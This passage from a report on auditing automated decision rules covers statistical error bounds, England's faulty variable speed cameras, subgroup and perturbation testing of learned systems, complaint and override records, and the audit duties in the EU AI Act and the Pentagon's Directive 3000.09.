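If 300 cases produce no failures, the bound is therefore 1 percent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Statisticians call the formula the *rule of three*. It is also a rule of thumb with a limited domain, because it overstates the bound for small samples. For ten cases, it gives 30 percent instead of the exact 26 percent.

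The rule also requires the cases to be independent, and dependence between them is a more serious problem than a small sample. Suppose the auditor's 30,000 activations all come from the same 30 days, and a fault appears only on days with a certain pattern of traffic. She then has only 30 independent observations for that fault, and the upper bound on the fault's rate is about 10 percent.

The bound also applies only to cases like the ones sampled. A million correct activations under steady limits would put the error rate for such limits below 3 in a million, but would not bound the error rate for a limit that changes twice in ten seconds.

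An audit also needs someone who can recognise a failure. An auditor with only the camera's photograph and stored limit would have classed all 2,650 wrong activations as correct.

The choice of denominator also matters. The government repeatedly described the errors as a share of all activations, and a later roads minister, Justin Madders, said that they affected cameras on about 0.2 percent of England's roads. The transport blogger Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, objects that the whole network of motorways and major A roads is only about 2.4 percent of English roads, so any fault on it will look tiny as a share of all roads. The most useful denominator for an auditor is the number of activations that followed a rapid change. If there were 5,300 of those (an invented figure), half were wrong. Checking 20 of them would almost certainly have exposed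 the fault, whereas a random sample of all activations would need about 6,800 for a 95 percent chance of including even one error.

### Coded rules: start with an inventory

To choose those 20 cases, the auditor must already suspect that rapid changes are a problem. If the rule is written in code, she can identify that possibility by listing every condition and threshold in the program. The list should include delays, default values and time limits, which programmers often don't think of as rules. For each entry she records where it came from, what evidence supports it, and which cases the evidence covered.

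The cameras' delay would have been an obvious entry to ask about. A figure like 17.33 seconds looks calculated, so there should have been a calculation to inspect. Any delay between two systems also raises the question of what happens if the first changes again before the second catches up.

The auditor next compares the cases a rule was made for with the cases it now receives. For every input, she looks for values from, say, the last three months that the original tests never included. She must also check combinations of inputs and their timing. Limits of 60 mph and 40 mph were both ordinary, but the tests may never have included two changes within 17 seconds. The signs' records would have shown how often this happened on the road.

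National Highways evidently had enough data to find the wrong activations, since it identified them after the fault came to light and gave the police data to trace the drivers. Matching the times of the sign changes with the times of the activations would probably have revealed them years earlier. It would have been nearly as easy to run a test on a closed stretch of road, with one person changing the sign twice in ten seconds while a colleague drove past at a legal speed.

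A more direct check compares the cue with the thing it stands for. In an amendment to a specification for enforcement cameras, the Home Office's scientific branch, HOSDB (2010), defined a method of photographing all the signs on a gantry, recognising the displayed limits automatically, and keeping the image with the evidence of the offence. This doesn't mean the HADECS3X cameras had to use the method, but such an image would have shown the limits displayed to every driver, as the dashcam did for one.

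Some entries on the list will have no known origin, because the author has left or the number came from an older product, as Ariane 5's guidance routine did. An auditor can't test all of these at once, so it makes sense to start with the ones whose failure would do the most harm. She also has to repeat the comparison when anything around the rule changes. For example, if engineers reprogram the signs to react faster to traffic, the cameras' delay can become too long even though nobody has changed the cameras.

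### Learned rules: change one thing at a time

A learned rule has no thresholds to list, so the auditor has to work from its results, starting by breaking them down by subgroup and situation. Suppose the greenhouse system, which waters plants when their leaves droop, correctly judges 97 percent of 950 photographs of ordinary beds but only 20 percent of 50 photographs of waterlogged ones. Its overall accuracy is still about 93 percent, so the auditor can't see the failure on waterlogged beds from that figure alone.

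In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a gap of this kind in three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph of the face. The programs were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. The researchers found the gap only because they had collected enough faces of each kind and divided the results by skin type and sex together. Small subgroups need extra cases, since even after a perfect score on 50 photographs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 percent.

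A breakdown of a system's results shows where it does badly but not which cue is responsible. To find that out, the auditor changes one cue without changing the right answer. If recolouring the soil in a photograph changes the system's decision about watering, the system was using soil colour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, turned this into a routine for testing language software. One of its tests replaces a place name in a customer's message about an airline, which shouldn't affect whether the software classes the message as positive or negative. In a small user study, people who followed the routine found almost three times as many faults as people who did not.

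The opposite test keeps the usual cue but changes the right answer. Drooping leaves normally mean that a plant is dry, so the auditor photographs plants that droop because their roots are waterlogged. If the records include no such plants, she can overwater a few seedlings. She needs both tests because, as the car-wash questions showed, a system can stop making one mistake by making the reverse mistake more often.

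Editing can also mislead the auditor. A photograph with artificially coloured soil may be unusual in other ways, and these could have changed the system's answer. To check, she can recolour something irrelevant, such as the greenhouse wall, by the same amount. If the answer changes just as often, the soil colour isn't the explanation.

Sometimes an auditor can check a cue without editing anything, because the records also contain a direct measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the patients' illnesses and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score,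 because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In the terms used earlier, this was at least partly a wrongly chosen goal. But costs can stand in for need where patients have similar access to care, so checking whether access was similar would also have revealed the problem.

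An auditor's best source of cues to test is often a record of the system's past mistakes.

### Overrides, complaints and reversals

People who encounter a misapplied rule often object long before anyone investigates. Staff override its answers, customers complain, and tribunals reverse its decisions. An auditor should collect records of all three and group them by the circumstances of each case. Ten complaints that all follow a sudden change of limit suggest a misapplied rule more strongly than a hundred spread evenly across the system's work, which may be ordinary error.

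Appeal totals are hard to interpret. Suppose an office makes 10,000 automated decisions, 100 people appeal, and 60 of them win. The office can report that 99.4 percent of its decisions stood, while a critic can report that 60 percent of appeals succeeded. Neither figure gives the true error rate, which also depends on how many of the other 9,900 decisions were wrong. Those who did not appeal may have had no grounds, or they may have lacked the time or the evidence, like many of the people who received Robodebt letters. The auditor has to check a random sample of the unappealed cases herself.

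The camera errors were especially unlikely to produce appeals, because few drivers can remember exactly which limit a sign displayed as they went under it, and most have no recording. *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, official guidance for drivers, explains that the police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. But as Westall points out, they rely on the integrity of the data they receive. A second person who reads the same wrong limit will usually reach the same wrong decision.

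Some complaints do arrive, but a single complaint is difficult to use. In *Speed camera in both directions faulty* (2022), an entry on National Highways' fault-reporting site, an anonymous driver wrote that a camera had flashed at 35 mph under a displayed limit of 40, and a week later at 57 mph under a limit of 60. Nobody has shown that this was connected to the delay, and the camera may have been broken or the driver mistaken. An auditor could have compared the report with the signs' records for those nights and searched for similar ones.

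Records of overrides have a different weakness. If staff haven't overridden a rule all year, the rule may be working perfectly, or staff may have stopped checking its results. The auditor can find out by inserting cases that the rule is known to get wrong and seeing whether staff override it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags.

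The company also has to respond when a report is right. Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* reports that National Highways first thought the M5 problem was confined to one location. That was a poor guess because other cameras were running the same software, and a faulty rule, unlike a cracked lens, would probably affect them too. The company stopped sending data from its variable-limit cameras to the police on 17 October 2025, 265 days after the police had reported the problem. If errors continued at their average rate, the cameras made about 480 more in that time.

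Ames quotes the review's reasons for the delay, including "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and "voices not heard". The review counted ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner.

The late discovery affected far more people than the errors did. Police chiefs told forces to cancel all variable-limit cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and the police dropped thousands of older penalties and prosecutions, so many people who had been speeding escaped punishment.

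What Car?'s *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined for speeding due to faulty speed cameras* reports that National Highways developed a data check to prevent more wrong prosecutions, in effect adding a domain check after the fact. Further testing found a second possible fault from the same upgrade. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) says that National Highways estimated the chance of the circumstances behind this second fault occurring at no more than 0.1 percent and had no evidence that it had affected any driver. The Home Office still revoked the cameras' *type approval*, the official status that makes their data easier to use as evidence in court. Ministers said they would not accept even a hypothetical risk of a wrong prosecution. Few automated systems could meet that standard, and the cameras presumably prevented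 some crashes, but courts have good reason to be stricter about evidence than a road engineer would be about a warning sign.

The cameras kept their approval throughout the years they made these mistakes, which is a reason to look closely at what people must check to meet an official requirement.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a place at school or a public benefit. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in these and other listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

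Many of the rules in this report would fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined to carry out operations automatically. On that reading, neither Robodebt's averaging nor a speed camera's fixed delay would count as AI. The Act mainly covers learned rules, although it could also cover a coded rule inside a larger AI system.

The company that supplies a high-risk system, which the Act calls the *provider*, has duties that match much of the auditor's list:

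- **Purpose.** The provider must state what the system is for, including the specific context and conditions of use.
- **Limits.** The instructions must give the system's accuracy and describe foreseeable circumstances in which using it could create risks.
- **Testing.** The provider must test the system against measures chosen in advance to suit its purpose, and its data must take account of the setting where people will use it.
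- **Oversight.** The people supervising the system must be able to understand its limits and set its answers aside. The Act mentions automation bias by name.

The provider must also build in automatic logging and collect data on how the system performs after release. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions, monitor it, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative enough for its purpose.

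Suppose the greenhouse system fell under these duties. Its provider gives its purpose as "tomatoes in loam", tests it on tomatoes in loam, reports 97 percent accuracy and trains the grower to override it. This is all true and well documented, but it doesn't reveal that the system is being used on cacti. The duties that apply after the sale might, because the grower has to consider whether her photographs suit the stated purpose and the provider has to study the results. Whether they notice depends on how carefully they look, since the Act doesn't prescribe a particular comparison between the test cases and the live ones.

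In most of the listed areas, the provider also assesses its own compliance, with no outside examiner. It may well search less thoroughly for unfamiliar cases than an examiner it didn't pay. The data requirement is stronger. A firm that had to show its X-ray data suited the hospitals it was selling to would have had some reason to compare results between hospitals, which is how researchers discovered the pneumonia network's failure.

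The written purpose is still worth having, because it gives an outside auditor something definite to compare with the logs.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The requirements below come from the January 2023 version. The update ordered in June 2026 may have changed them.

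The directive requires developers to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. It also requires a domain check with a fallback. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Training must cover what the system can and can't do.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. This requirement addresses the auditor's question of whether a rule is being used outside its domain more directly than anything in the AI Act, because a substantial change of setting is enough to trigger a review.

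Weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets, but they still need the testing. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is used for this kind of defense.

The review also depends on someone declaring that the intended use has changed. One change that contributed to the failure at Dhahran was that the crew left the Patriot system running for longer. A change like that appears first in operating records, so an audit has to include those records.

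In other cases, testing reveals a misplaced rule but nobody acts on the result, as happened with Patriot before the loss of the Tornado. It could help with both problems to also require the system's owner to give an outside auditor the logs of recent cases, let her choose the tests, and answer each finding in writing by a fixed date. An auditor of the English cameras might first have asked for records of every activation within a minute of a change in the speed limit.
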